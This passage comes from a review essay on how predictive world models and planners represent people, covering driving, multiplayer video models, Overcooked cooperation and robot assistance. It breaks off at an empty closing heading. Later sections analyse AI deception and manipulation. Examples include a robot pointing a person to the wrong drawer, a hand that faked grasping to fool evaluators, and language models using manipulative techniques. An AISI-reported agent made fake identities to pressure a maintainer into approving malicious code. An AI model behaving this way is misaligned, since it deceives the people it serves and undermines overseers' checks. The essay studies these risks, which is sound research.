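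RedMotion's motion encoder also has little information from which to represent a plan. It processes only the road user's own past movement, and the model brings in the map and traffic lights later. The features to which Taş and Wagner added their vectors could therefore reflect a driver's destination only as far as the car's movement had already revealed it.

In one example from Argoverse 2, Taş and Wagner took a car that was turning left and applied a strong shift towards "right". The model then forecast that the car would stop. If the direction had encoded what the driver meant to do, the forecast might have shown a right turn. Taş and Wagner suggest that the shift cancelled out the left turn, leaving the model with the features of a car that had barely moved. This is a single case, and a car partway through a left turn may have no sensible way to go right, but the result suggests that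 the direction encodes movement rather than intention.

The name researchers give a direction can also be misleading. Before refinement, the direction from "pedestrian" to "vehicle" was only about 11 degrees from the direction from "slow" to "fast", so using the first to turn a pedestrian into a vehicle would mostly make the pedestrian faster. Researchers who found a direction for "wants to turn left" would similarly need to check that it was not just "has begun to turn left".

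A stricter test would use pairs of cars that approach a junction in the same lane with the same recent movement but later go different ways. The only clue would be something earlier, such as one driver changing lanes to get there. To predict the turn, a probe would need information beyond the car's current movement. Shifting the features along the direction the probe found should then change the predicted exit but not the speed. Researchers have begun to probe for future events as well as past ones. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes probes for a driving network's own plan and its predictions about surrounding vehicles.

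### Video models that receive every player's actions

Multiplayer world models combine video with recorded actions from several agents. They start from an image of what each player sees and use the players' actions to generate what each player sees next. Three papers from the first half of 2026 describe such models: *Solaris* (Savva, Michel and colleagues, 2026), *Gamma-World* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) and *MultiWorld* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

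| Model | Agents | Source of the behaviour | What the tests measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solaris | Two Minecraft players | Scripted bots | Picture quality, movement, memory, building, agreement between views |
| Gamma-World | Two to four Minecraft players; two robot arms | Coordinated bots; recordings of real robots | Picture quality and closeness to the real footage |
| MultiWorld | Two players of *It Takes Two*; two to four simulated robots | Human players; a robot simulator | Picture quality, obedience to the given actions, agreement between views |

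With footage of agents that cooperate, fight and chase each other, these models might seem the most likely to learn about intentions. Their inputs make this unnecessary. Savva and colleagues define the task as

p(x) = Πₜ p(xᵗ | x^{<t}, a^{<t})

where xᵗ stands for both players' views at time t, and a^{<t} for both players' actions up to that point. Gamma-World likewise takes a separate action sequence for each agent. For Minecraft, each action has 23 controls, such as "jump" and "attack", and two numbers for camera movement. MultiWorld receives the joint action of all agents at every frame. Two newer models, *PAWA* (2026) and *Multics* (2026), both from October, follow the same pattern.

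To see what this changes, suppose that a model receives only player A's action and has to predict what happens next. It must average over what player B might do:

p(next | past, a_A) = Σ_{a_B} p(next | past, a_A, a_B) · p(a_B | past)

B's goal affects only the last factor, the probability of each action that B might take. When the model also receives B's action, the sum shrinks to a single term and that factor disappears. In the earlier example of the hand above the table, three movements towards the cup raised the probability of another from 0.6 to 0.756 because they were evidence about what the person wanted. A model that is told the next movement will be towards the cup can give it a probability of 1 whether she wants the cup or the book, so inferring her goal would not reduce its error.

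The models still have to learn a lot about other agents. When one player turns around, Solaris has to generate what comes into that player's view, including the other player. Working out what someone can see is part of working out what they believe. But Solaris generates these views unreliably. A video-language model judged its clips correct 62.5% of the time when one player had turned away and back while the other kept watching, and 37.5% of the time when both had turned away. Savva and colleagues acknowledge that the model loses track of the players' shared situation when they leave each other's view, which is when false beliefs tend to arise.

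Minecraft's animals and monsters have no recorded actions, so Solaris has to predict their behavior from the scene, as Genie does with characters the user doesn't control. A few rules, such as "monsters approach players", would be enough to predict much of this behavior.

### Withholding the actions

A model has to predict other players if it doesn't receive their actions. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026) contrasts its four-player model of the car-football game Rocket League with an older one, the World and Human Action Model. The older model learned from four-against-four matches but received only one player's controls, so it had to treat the other seven players as part of the environment. It is therefore a more natural place to look for representations of intentions than the newer multiplayer models, though less useful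 as a simulator.

Hu and colleagues found that their multiplayer models predicted matches much better than single-player versions did. They attribute this to the extra views and actions, which reduce uncertainty about the future, including what the other players will do. But a model that is given the other players' actions doesn't have to predict them, and predicting them might have led the model to learn about the players' goals.

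If researchers withheld a player's actions during training, the model would have to predict that player's behavior from the scene. Good predictions would still not show that it had inferred the player's intentions, because cars in Rocket League nearly always chase the ball, defend a goal or collect boosts, and a model could predict much of this from their positions.

The scripted bots in Solaris would allow a clearer test, because the researchers know what each bot is doing in every episode. They could retrain the model with some actions withheld, then choose two scripts that contain a similar scene, such as a bot walking towards its partner either to fight or to help build a wall. Both clips would end with the bot approaching, and only earlier events would show which script it was following. If the generated bot attacked after one clip and built after the other, the model's predictions would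 depend on evidence about the bot's purpose. The researchers would also have to remove simpler clues, such as whether the bot was holding a sword or a block.

The same gap appears when a robot uses one of these models to decide what to do. The robot can propose its own actions, but it isn't given the next actions of the woman in the kitchen, so another component has to supply them. If that component doesn't account for what she wants, even a perfect simulator will predict the wrong future.

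## How a planner uses predictions about people, and what this adds to cooperation

A planner that uses a world model proposes several actions, uses the model to predict the result of each, and carries out the action whose predicted result scores best. It then observes what happened and starts again. If a person is nearby, the predicted results include the person's response.

### Planning a robot arm's movements

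Assran and colleagues made V-JEPA 2-AC, the planning version of V-JEPA 2, by freezing the original encoder and training a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a remote-controlled robot arm. The predictor learns to predict the features of the next frame from the features of the frames so far, the position of the robot's hand and the hand's next movement.

The planner starts from a picture of the desired result, such as the hand gripping a cup. It scores a series of T movements by how far the predicted features are from the features of that picture:

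error = ‖ P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal ‖₁

Here a₁ to a_T are the movements, s is the current position of the hand, z is the features of the current camera image, z_goal is the features of the goal picture, and P gives the predicted features after the last movement. The search has four steps:

1. Sample 800 possible movements at random.
2. Predict the result of each and calculate its error.
3. Keep the movements with the lowest errors, sample new ones around them, and repeat until there have been ten rounds.
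4. Make the first movement, take a new camera image and plan again.

Planning each action took 16 seconds on one graphics card. With a version of Nvidia's Cosmos that generates video, it took four minutes, even with a tenth as many samples.

The table compares V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, a model that learned to imitate recorded robot movements. Each figure is the average of ten attempts in each of two labs that weren't in the training footage.

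| Task (percentage of attempts that succeeded) | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a given place | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move a cup already in the hand | 75 | 15 |
| Move a box already in the hand | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65 | 10 |

Surprisingly, picking up a cup and moving it succeeded more often than just grasping it. This may be because the longer task came with two extra pictures of intermediate stages, but with 20 attempts per task, the difference could also be chance.

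These results show that a planner can use features learned mostly from watching video. They involve only objects, and several things would have to change before the same system could plan around people. The predictor can learn little about how people react to a robot arm from footage of the arm. In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one movement ahead, and the training frames are a quarter of a second apart, whereas a person may take several seconds to respond. Looking further ahead is difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. A goal picture is also a poor way to describe help, because it can show an open drawer but not that someone has found what she was looking for.

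### The tool in the drawer

Suppose a woman needs a tool and believes it is in drawer A, but it is really in drawer B. A robot that has seen where the tool is can stay silent, tell her the truth or point to drawer A. Its model predicts that she will open B with probability 0.1 if it stays silent, 0.95 if it tells her the truth and 0.02 if it points to A. Speaking or pointing costs the robot 0.5 points. The planner scores each action as

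score = 10 × p(desired result | action) − cost of the action

| Robot's action | Probability that she opens B | Score if the robot gains 10 when she opens B | Score if the robot gains 10 when B stays shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0.10 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Tell her the truth | 0.95 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Point to drawer A | 0.02 | −0.3 | 9.3 |

The robot tells her the truth under the first objective and points her to the wrong drawer under the second. The predictor is the same in both cases, so whether the robot helps or deceives her depends only on the objective. The second objective need not mention deception. For example, the robot's designers might just want drawer B to stay shut because it also holds something fragile.

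Pointing beats silence by only 0.3 because she is already mistaken. It is worthwhile only if its penalty is less than 10 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.8.

Suppose the robot's model assumes that people know where things are. It predicts that she will open B with probability 0.95 whatever the robot does, so speaking and pointing both look like wasted effort, and the robot stays silent whether its objective is to help her or to keep B shut. If the objective is to help, it predicts a score of 9.5 but gets 1.0 on average, eight points less than if it had told her. If the objective is to keep B shut, it gets 9.0, but only because she was already wrong. A video generator whose characters act on facts they cannot know would lead a planner into the same mistake.

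A robot whose goal is to help may not need a very good model of her beliefs, however. Let q be the probability that she is mistaken, and suppose that if she is not, she opens B with probability 0.95 whether or not the robot speaks. Silence then scores 9.5 − 8.5q and telling her the truth scores 9.0, so speaking is better when q is above about 0.06. A robot that always announced where the tool was would do nearly as well as one that worked out what she believed. If speaking instead lowered the score by 4 points, perhaps because she is doing delicate work, it would be better only when q was above about 0.47, and a good estimate of her belief would help much more.

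*Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* uses a similar case, a user who is wrong about a cup in a drawer, to argue that robots need to model mental states. They do when helping takes a lot of effort or there are too many things to announce. In other cases a simple habit can produce good teamwork, so good teamwork is weak evidence that an agent models its partner.

### Cooking with a human partner

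Much of the evidence on cooperation with real people comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two players move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. The five kitchens pose different problems. In one, the players easily get in each other's way, and in another, a counter separates them so that neither can make and serve a soup alone.

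Wrong expectations about another player can hurt an agent in cooperation in a way that they do not in competition. If an agent expects a perfect opponent, the opponent's mistakes can only help it. In a cooperative example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent expects its partner to make the best move, which would give them both 8 points. The partner makes a different move, and they get 1.

The researchers compared three kinds of agent:

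- Self-play agents trained with copies of themselves.
- Population agents trained with a small group of other agents.
- Human-aware agents trained with a model of human play, a network that imitated people in about 16 recorded games per kitchen, split between this model and a second one.

The second imitation network stood in for an unfamiliar person in simulated tests. Self-play agents scored much worse with it than with copies of themselves. Human-aware agents did much better with it, but not as well as agents that had trained with that network.

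Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner in two of the kitchens. It did well when it had an exact model of its partner. When it used one imitation network to predict a partner controlled by the other, it got stuck in loops and did far worse, even though both networks imitated people in the same kitchen. The researchers had made the networks' choices deterministic to keep the search manageable, so the planner treated each prediction as certain. A robot planning around people would need probabilities like those in the drawer example, because its predictions will often be wrong.

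Sixty people then played, each with one kind of agent. The human-aware agents scored higher than both other kinds in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the two in the rest. Their overall advantage over self-play agents was statistically significant (p = 0.01). This analysis left out 41 games, mostly because the players seemed to be testing the agents' limits instead of cooperating. With those games included, the advantage over self-play agents fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), but the advantage over population agents remained significant.

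The self-play agents failed in a similar way to the agents that each had a favourite landmark. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they stuck to one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The human-aware agents used both pots, and sometimes led and sometimes followed.

This is good evidence that predicting people helps an agent work with them, but not that the agent has to represent their intentions. The human model only copied the moves that people tended to make in similar positions. Both players could also see the whole kitchen, so neither had a false belief about where the onions were.

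### Do agents need data from people?

Carroll and colleagues considered whether their result could instead have arisen simply because training with an erratic imitation of a person exposes an agent to more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, but later work made it more plausible.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents and saved three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to cook with all 96. When 114 people played with each kind of agent, teams with the new agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with a human-aware agent, and people preferred the new agent as a partner. The human-aware agents still did better than the self-play agents.

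Training with partners of varied skill was crucial. Removing the untrained and half-trained partners from training cut the new agent's average from 10.6 deliveries per game to 4.7 when it played with an imitation of a human player, and from 8.6 to 1.0 when it played with partners that acted at random.

But there was only one kind of soup, so every partner had the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person trying to make tomato soup with an agent trained by this method. The agent ignored the person's moves and added onions, which made the mixture worthless. Training with partners that differ only in skill doesn't prepare an agent for a partner with a different goal.

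*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) partly reversed the 2021 result in a test of nine kinds of agent with 80 people. In a new kitchen that allowed both onion and tomato soup, the human-aware agent did better than every earlier method that used only artificial partners in training. Data from people may therefore matter more when partners can have different goals, although this comparison comes from a single kitchen.

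The best results came from combining the two approaches. Liang and colleagues trained a network to compress a player's recorded game into a short list of numbers that captures the player's style, and to generate the player's moves from that list. By varying the numbers, they created new partners for an agent to train with. They trained the network on artificial players first, then adjusted it with a small amount of human data. The agent scored 43% more than the best earlier method in the new kitchen, and 60% more in an older one.

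#### Who is doing the cooking?

Team scores can hide how well an agent works with its partner, since people often make up for an agent's failings by doing more themselves. A skilled agent can also make up for a person who contributes little. In the Overcooked experiment in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), the agent could do most of the work alone. People delivered a larger share of the dishes over time, but the team's score hardly changed.

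Measures more specific than the score help show how well an agent cooperates. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which tested agents with 40 people, also counts the collisions between person and agent for each delivery. A high score with many collisions suggests that the agent cooks quickly but doesn't accommodate its partner well.

### Learning to predict the partner

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, added prediction to this kind of training. Their agent, CECP, practises with varied partners in thousands of randomly generated kitchens. It also learns to predict the next state of the game, and its training maximises

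expected score − λ × average of [ −ln p(next state | z, a) ]

where z is the network's summary of the game so far, a is the agent's own action and λ sets how much prediction matters. Unlike the multiplayer video models, CECP isn't given its partner's action, so it has to anticipate it.

In a study with 73 people and two kitchens, CECP had the highest average score of six agents. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five had trained in those layouts. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

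When the researchers removed the prediction task, CECP's scores with unfamiliar AI partners clearly dropped. They report no such comparison with human partners, so it is uncertain how much prediction contributed to CECP's results with people.

The summary z contains information about the partner. A linear classifier could tell from z whether an AI partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. When the researchers applied the classifier to games with people, its estimates loosely matched how much experience the players said they had. CECP also predicted people's movements better than chance.

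CECP's choices also depended on the partner's skill. In one situation, it held an onion near a pot containing one onion, while another pot contained two. It tended to use the nearer pot when the partner was skilled, since the partner would probably fill the other, but tended to finish filling the fuller pot when the partner was poor, so that at least one soup got made.

This is probably the best evidence so far that learning to predict a partner makes an agent a better teammate. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that z captures a partner's general skill rather than specific intentions. They also didn't alter z to test whether the skill information in it causes the change in behaviour.

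CECP isn't a planner either, because it doesn't choose actions by comparing predicted futures. Prediction shapes z during training, and a separate part of the network picks actions directly from z. CECP may still contain some of what a planner would need. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* cites a result from Google DeepMind that any agent able to complete multi-step tasks implicitly contains a model of how its environment changes. In Overcooked, that environment includes the partner. But an agent with a single task may need to model only the aspects of its partner that affect that task, and in these kitchens the partner's skill may be enough.

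### Acting on what partners know

The drawer example only works if someone lacks information, which can't happen in a kitchen where everyone sees everything. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models, rather than video models, on cooperation with unequal information.

The benchmark has 300 tasks in simulated homes, most of them for three agents. Each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and send only a few messages. At the end, the researchers ask each agent directly what another agent knows. They kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information, so that failures would be more likely to come from coordination than from navigation or handling objects.

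The table shows four of the seven models tested, all older than today's best models. Each model tried each task three times, and the figures are averages over all attempts.

| Model | Standard tasks completed (%) | Belief questions, standard tasks (%) | Hard tasks completed (%) | Belief questions, hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
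| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |

On the hard tasks, no model completed any task in all three attempts, although the seven models averaged 45.0% on the belief questions. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often identify what their partners know but cannot reliably act on it.

The zero is less striking given that the best model on the hard tasks completed 8.3% of its attempts. If all the tasks were equally difficult for it, it would succeed three times in a row on fewer than one task in 1,500.

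The gap between answering and acting also depends on the tasks. On the standard tasks, both Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered the belief questions correctly. To generate the hard tasks, the researchers used a set of examples in which 90% were tasks that models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard tasks. This selects for low completion rates but not for low scores on the questions, so it may have created part of the gap.

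The individual failures are more convincing. The researchers checked 40 by hand and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. One agent opened a fridge but never told the teammates who needed to know. Another reported which cabinet to use only after its partner had put the object on the wrong one. GPT-6 made a similar mistake in Yin and colleagues' planning study, where it correctly predicted its partner's choice but made a plan that didn't account for it.

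These agents resemble a robot that can say "she thinks the tool is in A" but doesn't tell her it isn't there. A planner that scored every possible message by its predicted effect would be less likely to make this mistake, because its choice would depend directly on the prediction. But it would need a model of how messages change beliefs, which a correct description of someone's current beliefs doesn't provide.

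### Robots that help before anyone asks

Some recent robots infer what a person is trying to do, often partly from words, and offer help. In *ProVox* (2025), for example, people first tell the robot their goals and preferences, and the robot then suggests helpful actions as they work together.

*Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that helps a person without being given instructions. The robot monitors a table with a depth camera and waits until the person has finished moving something. A vision-language model, with no extra training for the tasks, then compares pictures from before and after the change. It either chooses an object for the arm to move or makes the arm wait. If the model can't determine which object to move, the robot can ask the person.

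The researchers tested the robot on 120 real events:

- In 60, a person added a number block to an unfinished sum and the robot had to complete it.
- In 30, a person sorted three items onto fruit and vegetable mats and the robot had to place the fourth.
- In 30, a person brought out a peeler and the robot had to move a potato to the cutting board.

Liu and colleagues report that their system performed about as well without instructions as versions that received them, which is useful because the person doesn't have to say anything. But each task was designed to have one correct response, and the evaluation measured whether the robot's response was appropriate, not how much time it saved. The robot also worked from still pictures rather than video.

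None of these robots chooses its actions by using a predictive video model to forecast how a person will respond. A fair test could use the two drawers, with people who sometimes know where the tool is and sometimes don't. One robot would speak only when its model predicted a mistake, a second would always say where the tool was, and a third would never speak. The researchers would measure how long people took to find the tool and how often the robot interrupted them needlessly. The first robot would have to do better than both of the others to show that its predictions about people were useful.

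Such a robot would also have to account for how its own movements affect people. *Visual Proactivity* (2026) describes a robot that shows people what it is about to do. In its example, a man is heading for one of several places to hand over an object, sees the robot moving towards another, and goes there instead. If the robot had predicted his goal before choosing its own movement, the prediction would have been wrong, because the movement changed his goal. A planner that predicts this change can avoid a collision, and can also use its own movements to direct him to a place it chooses.

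## When prediction serves manipulation or deception

Influence is any effect that one agent's behaviour has on another's, such as when a robot moves towards a table so that a man will bring an object there. Most influence is harmless. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Deception is causing or maintaining a false belief in someone because the belief serves the deceiver's objective. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats deception as a special case of manipulation, and distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which removes options, and from nudging, which rearranges them.

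### What each of them requires

Suppose a warehouse robot scores points whenever an aisle stays empty. It could park across the aisle, which is influence and arguably coercion. It could sound a siren that startles people into turning back, which is manipulation. Or it could put a wet-floor sign on a dry floor, which is deception.

| Robot's action | The least it needs to predict | What a model of the person adds |
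|---|---|---|
| Park across the aisle | People don't climb over robots | Goals: who will take another route and who will wait |
| Sound a siren | People back away from sudden noise | Goals: who needs something from the aisle badly enough to go in anyway |
| Put a sign on a dry floor | People avoid areas with such signs | Beliefs: who has just walked down the aisle and knows it is dry |

The robot could learn any of the three from a record of what people did after each action, without representing goals or beliefs. A model of goals matters when the robot tailors its pressure to one person, since a false promise works only if it offers something that person wants. A model of beliefs matters when the robot has to devise a deception it has never tried, or predict who will see through it.

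### Steering an opponent

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, tested whether an agent could learn to exploit its effect on another agent. The two meet repeatedly. The other agent keeps to one strategy during each meeting, then may change it depending on what happened. The learner never observes the strategy directly. It has three parts:

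- The encoder turns the learner's record of the last meeting into eight numbers, z, which predict the other agent's next strategy.
- The decoder takes z, the current state and the learner's action, and predicts the next state and reward.
- The policy chooses the learner's actions from the current state and z.

The encoder and decoder train together to maximise

Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, previous meeting)

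where sₜ is the state, aₜ the learner's action and rₜ its reward. Nobody labels the strategies, so z comes to contain whatever about the other agent helps to predict what will happen to the learner. The policy maximises the total reward over all meetings, with later ones counting for less. It can therefore gain by giving up some reward now if that leads the other agent to a more convenient strategy. The researchers added no separate reward for influence.

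In one simulation, the learner had to reach a hidden target on a circle. Between meetings, the target moved one step clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on whether the learner had finished inside or outside the circle. A version that maximised only the current meeting's reward followed the target accurately. The full version earned more reward by deliberately overshooting or stopping short, which kept the target moving back and forth near the learner's starting point.

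The researchers then had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the learner had last blocked. The learner blocked 18% of shots when it moved at random. A standard reinforcement-learning method specialised in defending one half of the table and blocked 44% of the last 100 shots, while the new method blocked 91%.

The learner also received a bonus for blocks on the left. The striker shot left 41% of the time against the full version, but spread its shots evenly over left, middle and right against the version that ignored future meetings. The striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so the learner could steer at most 50% of shots to the left. The average reward per shot rose from 1.00 to 1.15.

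Three other simulations, a lunar lander and two driving tasks, could not test steering because all of the other agent's strategies were equally good for the learner. The researchers also did not manage to test steering on people, because the full version had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when people shot imprecisely. They instead tested the simpler version against one expert player, and it blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 for the standard method.

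The air hockey striker in Xie and colleagues' study is a scripted robot, so it has no judgement to bypass, although they write that the learner "manipulates" it. The encoder only needed to represent that the next shot would not go where the last block had been. This is information about what the striker will do, and it involves no belief that the striker could be wrong about.

### Steering people in a kitchen

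Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) tested influence on people in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using the cooking game Overcooked. Their agents learned only from recordings of people playing together. For the first experiment, the researchers recorded 20 games under the usual rules and five in which one player earned a small bonus for moving ingredients onto counters, without the other player knowing.

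They then changed the scoring. In one kitchen, a soup earned double if the human partner delivered it. In another, a soup made only of tomatoes earned double. People who play for the usual score have no reason to do either, so the agent had to change its partner's behavior.

The agent learned a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which estimates the points that will follow:

Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

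Here r is the immediate reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ makes later points count for slightly less. Suppose one recorded player puts a plate on a counter by mistake and earns nothing. In another game, a player sees a plate nearby, picks it up and delivers a soup. If the second sequence is worth 40 points and γ is 0.99, putting a plate beside the partner is worth 0 + 0.99 × 40 = 39.6, although nobody in the recordings did it for that purpose. An agent that only imitated the first player would have no reason to choose that moment or that counter. The training method also lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the recordings, because those estimates are unreliable.

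Ten people played a total of 30 games with each agent in each kitchen. The new agent outscored one that imitated all the recordings, one that imitated only the ten best games, and one trained with simulated partners using Strouse and colleagues' method. In one game, it left a plate next to its partner and went to fetch ingredients. The partner dropped an onion and plated the soup. The researchers found the parts of this sequence in the recordings, but not the whole sequence.

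This agent influenced people even though it saw only the current state of the kitchen and had no separate, explicit model of what its partner wanted.

#### Changing a person's strategy

In the second experiment, Hong and colleagues gave the agent an encoder like the one used for air hockey. It estimates the partner's strategy from the last few steps and updates the estimate during the game. They trained the encoder with a decoder that used the estimate to predict the next state, and they penalized abrupt changes in the estimate. Tomato soups again earned double. The agent learned to stand between its partner and the onions, and to return to its own work once the partner headed for the tomatoes.

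The agent trained to predict its partner scored higher with people than an agent that received the same history but had no prediction task. This is evidence that learning to predict a partner can make an agent better at steering that partner, although the test involved only ten people and two kitchens.

The researchers offer two reasons to think that the people really changed. One is that scores were much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, but games start with empty pots, so some of that rise would happen without any influence. The stronger reason is that all the agents scored about the same when the partner was a script that always fetched onions, so the new agent was not simply a better cook. But a partner that never changes gives an agent nothing to adapt to. Testing the agents with a script that switched between onions and tomatoes on a fixed schedule would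 help distinguish changing a partner's plans from adapting to them.

Leaving the plate resembles a nudge as Akbulut and colleagues define it, and blocking the onions is closer to what they define as coercion. Neither action gave anyone a false belief.

### What carries over to other ends

Both projects had benign aims, but neither method requires them. Hong and colleagues turned the same recordings into training data for new tasks by changing the points awarded for each outcome. Someone could award points when a partner does all the tedious work, and the agent would search the recordings for ways to get the partner to do it.

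Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, show how little has to change. They took Xie and colleagues' way of modelling a partner and gave the agent a different reward:

R = (1 − β) R_task − β d(z_now, z_before)

The distance d measures how much the partner's estimated strategy has changed since their last interaction. When β is 1, the agent's only aim is to keep that strategy from changing. This aim is reasonable because a partner with steady habits is easier to work with, and the method improved scores in simulated tasks such as driving and handling objects. But the same term could keep a person in a habit that suits the system but not the person.

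Other aspects may not carry over easily. An agent that learns from recordings can only combine steps that appear in them. The people in Hong and colleagues' study were playing a cooperative game and had little reason to resist. Someone who notices a trick may respond differently next time, as in Xie and colleagues' example of a driver who sees an autonomous car brake for no reason and avoids it from then on.

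Repeated meetings therefore make crude tricks backfire, but they can make patient ones worthwhile. In the same example, the car does best by first earning the driver's trust and then using it to slow the driver down near roadworks. The car uses that trust for a good purpose, but fraudsters also earn trust before exploiting it.

### The hand that seemed to grasp

A system can also mislead people without planning to. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents without giving them a score for the task. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, a network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the agent's reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took a person less than an hour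 to make.

OpenAI also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a later analysis of this kind of training, points out that the evaluators saw the scene from only one angle.

The system could learn to mislead the evaluators without representing what they believed. Suppose that real attempts to grasp look successful 40% of the time because grasping is hard, while hovering in front of the object looks successful 90% of the time. Trial and error will favour hovering, because reward depends on how the clip looks. OpenAI kept the learning method the same but added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. If the lines cut hovering's apparent success rate to 5%, trial and error will favour real grasps instead.

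The hand earned its reward because the evaluators held a false belief, so its behaviour fits the definition of deception used here, although many people would reserve the word for something more deliberate. Misleading behaviour does not require a model of beliefs, but such a model would change how the behaviour arises. The hand had to discover the trick during training, where people were watching and could notice it. A planner that predicts what an observer will conclude from a given angle could find the same trick before it moves, and a different trick for an observer standing somewhere else.

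### Evidence from conversations

Experiments on whether AI systems manipulate people have mainly tested language models. A March 2026 study by Akbulut and colleagues is among the largest, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. It tested Gemini 3 Pro, which is no longer a leading model.

Each participant rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. They then learned more about it in one of three ways:

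- **Cards.** They read short arguments that favoured one side.
- **Goal only.** They exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side but not to invent facts or deceive.
- **Told to manipulate.** They did the same with a model that also had instructions to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

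Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or staking part of their payment. The investments and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained this at the end.

In the policy conversations, another language model found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of responses from the model told to manipulate. It also found them in 8.8% of responses from the model given only a goal, so manipulation can appear without an instruction to manipulate. The next table, calculated from the published counts, gives the percentage of participants initially opposed to the position being argued who ended up on the other side of the midpoint.

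| Subject | Cards (%) | Goal only (%) | Told to manipulate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Investment | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Supplements | 46 | 41 | 55 |

Conversation changed many more minds than cards did on policy and investments, but more than tripling the rate of manipulative techniques made no significant difference to how many people switched sides on either subject. On supplements, the higher rate did make a significant difference, though the model given only a goal did no better than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more.

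These figures measure persuasion of every kind, including good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that some of the effect on investments may come from people being able to ask questions. Their automated judge is also less reliable than the percentages imply. It was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on deliberately difficult ones.

The study also did not test whether the model had worked out what each participant believed. Researchers could compare live conversations with ones in which the model's messages came from a session with a different participant who had started with the same view. If live conversations changed more minds, the model's ability to respond to the individual would be part of the reason.

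The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported more worrying behaviour outside such studies. During one of its tests, an AI agent created fake online identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

All of this evidence concerns systems that learned about people largely from text and act on them through text. There is no comparable evidence for a planner that uses a predictive video model.

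### The case for keeping people out of the model

If knowledge of people makes manipulation easier, one response is to build systems with less of that knowledge. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that safety researchers should put much more effort into this option. They use "human models" to mean both models of what people want or approve of and models of how people think and behave.

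Their main argument concerns checking a system's work. Imagine a system that designs a city's transport network, and reviewers who can judge a design only by how good it looks. Suppose 20% of its designs are good, all of the good ones look good, and 10% of the bad ones do too. A design that looks good is then good with probability

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.71

Now suppose the system has learned what convinces reviewers, and 60% of its bad designs look good. The probability that an approved design is good falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.29. The reviewers are doing the same job as before, but their approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

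They also worry that a bug or a small design change could turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them. The example of the two drawers supports this, since changing the objective was enough to make a helpful robot deceptive. They add that a system that has learned people's values could pursue the opposite of them because of a single sign error, or that others could threaten those values to extort something from the system. They also mention that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

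The argument applies directly to video models. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in computer-generated worlds is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Much of V-JEPA 2's training footage shows people.

### The case for modelling people well

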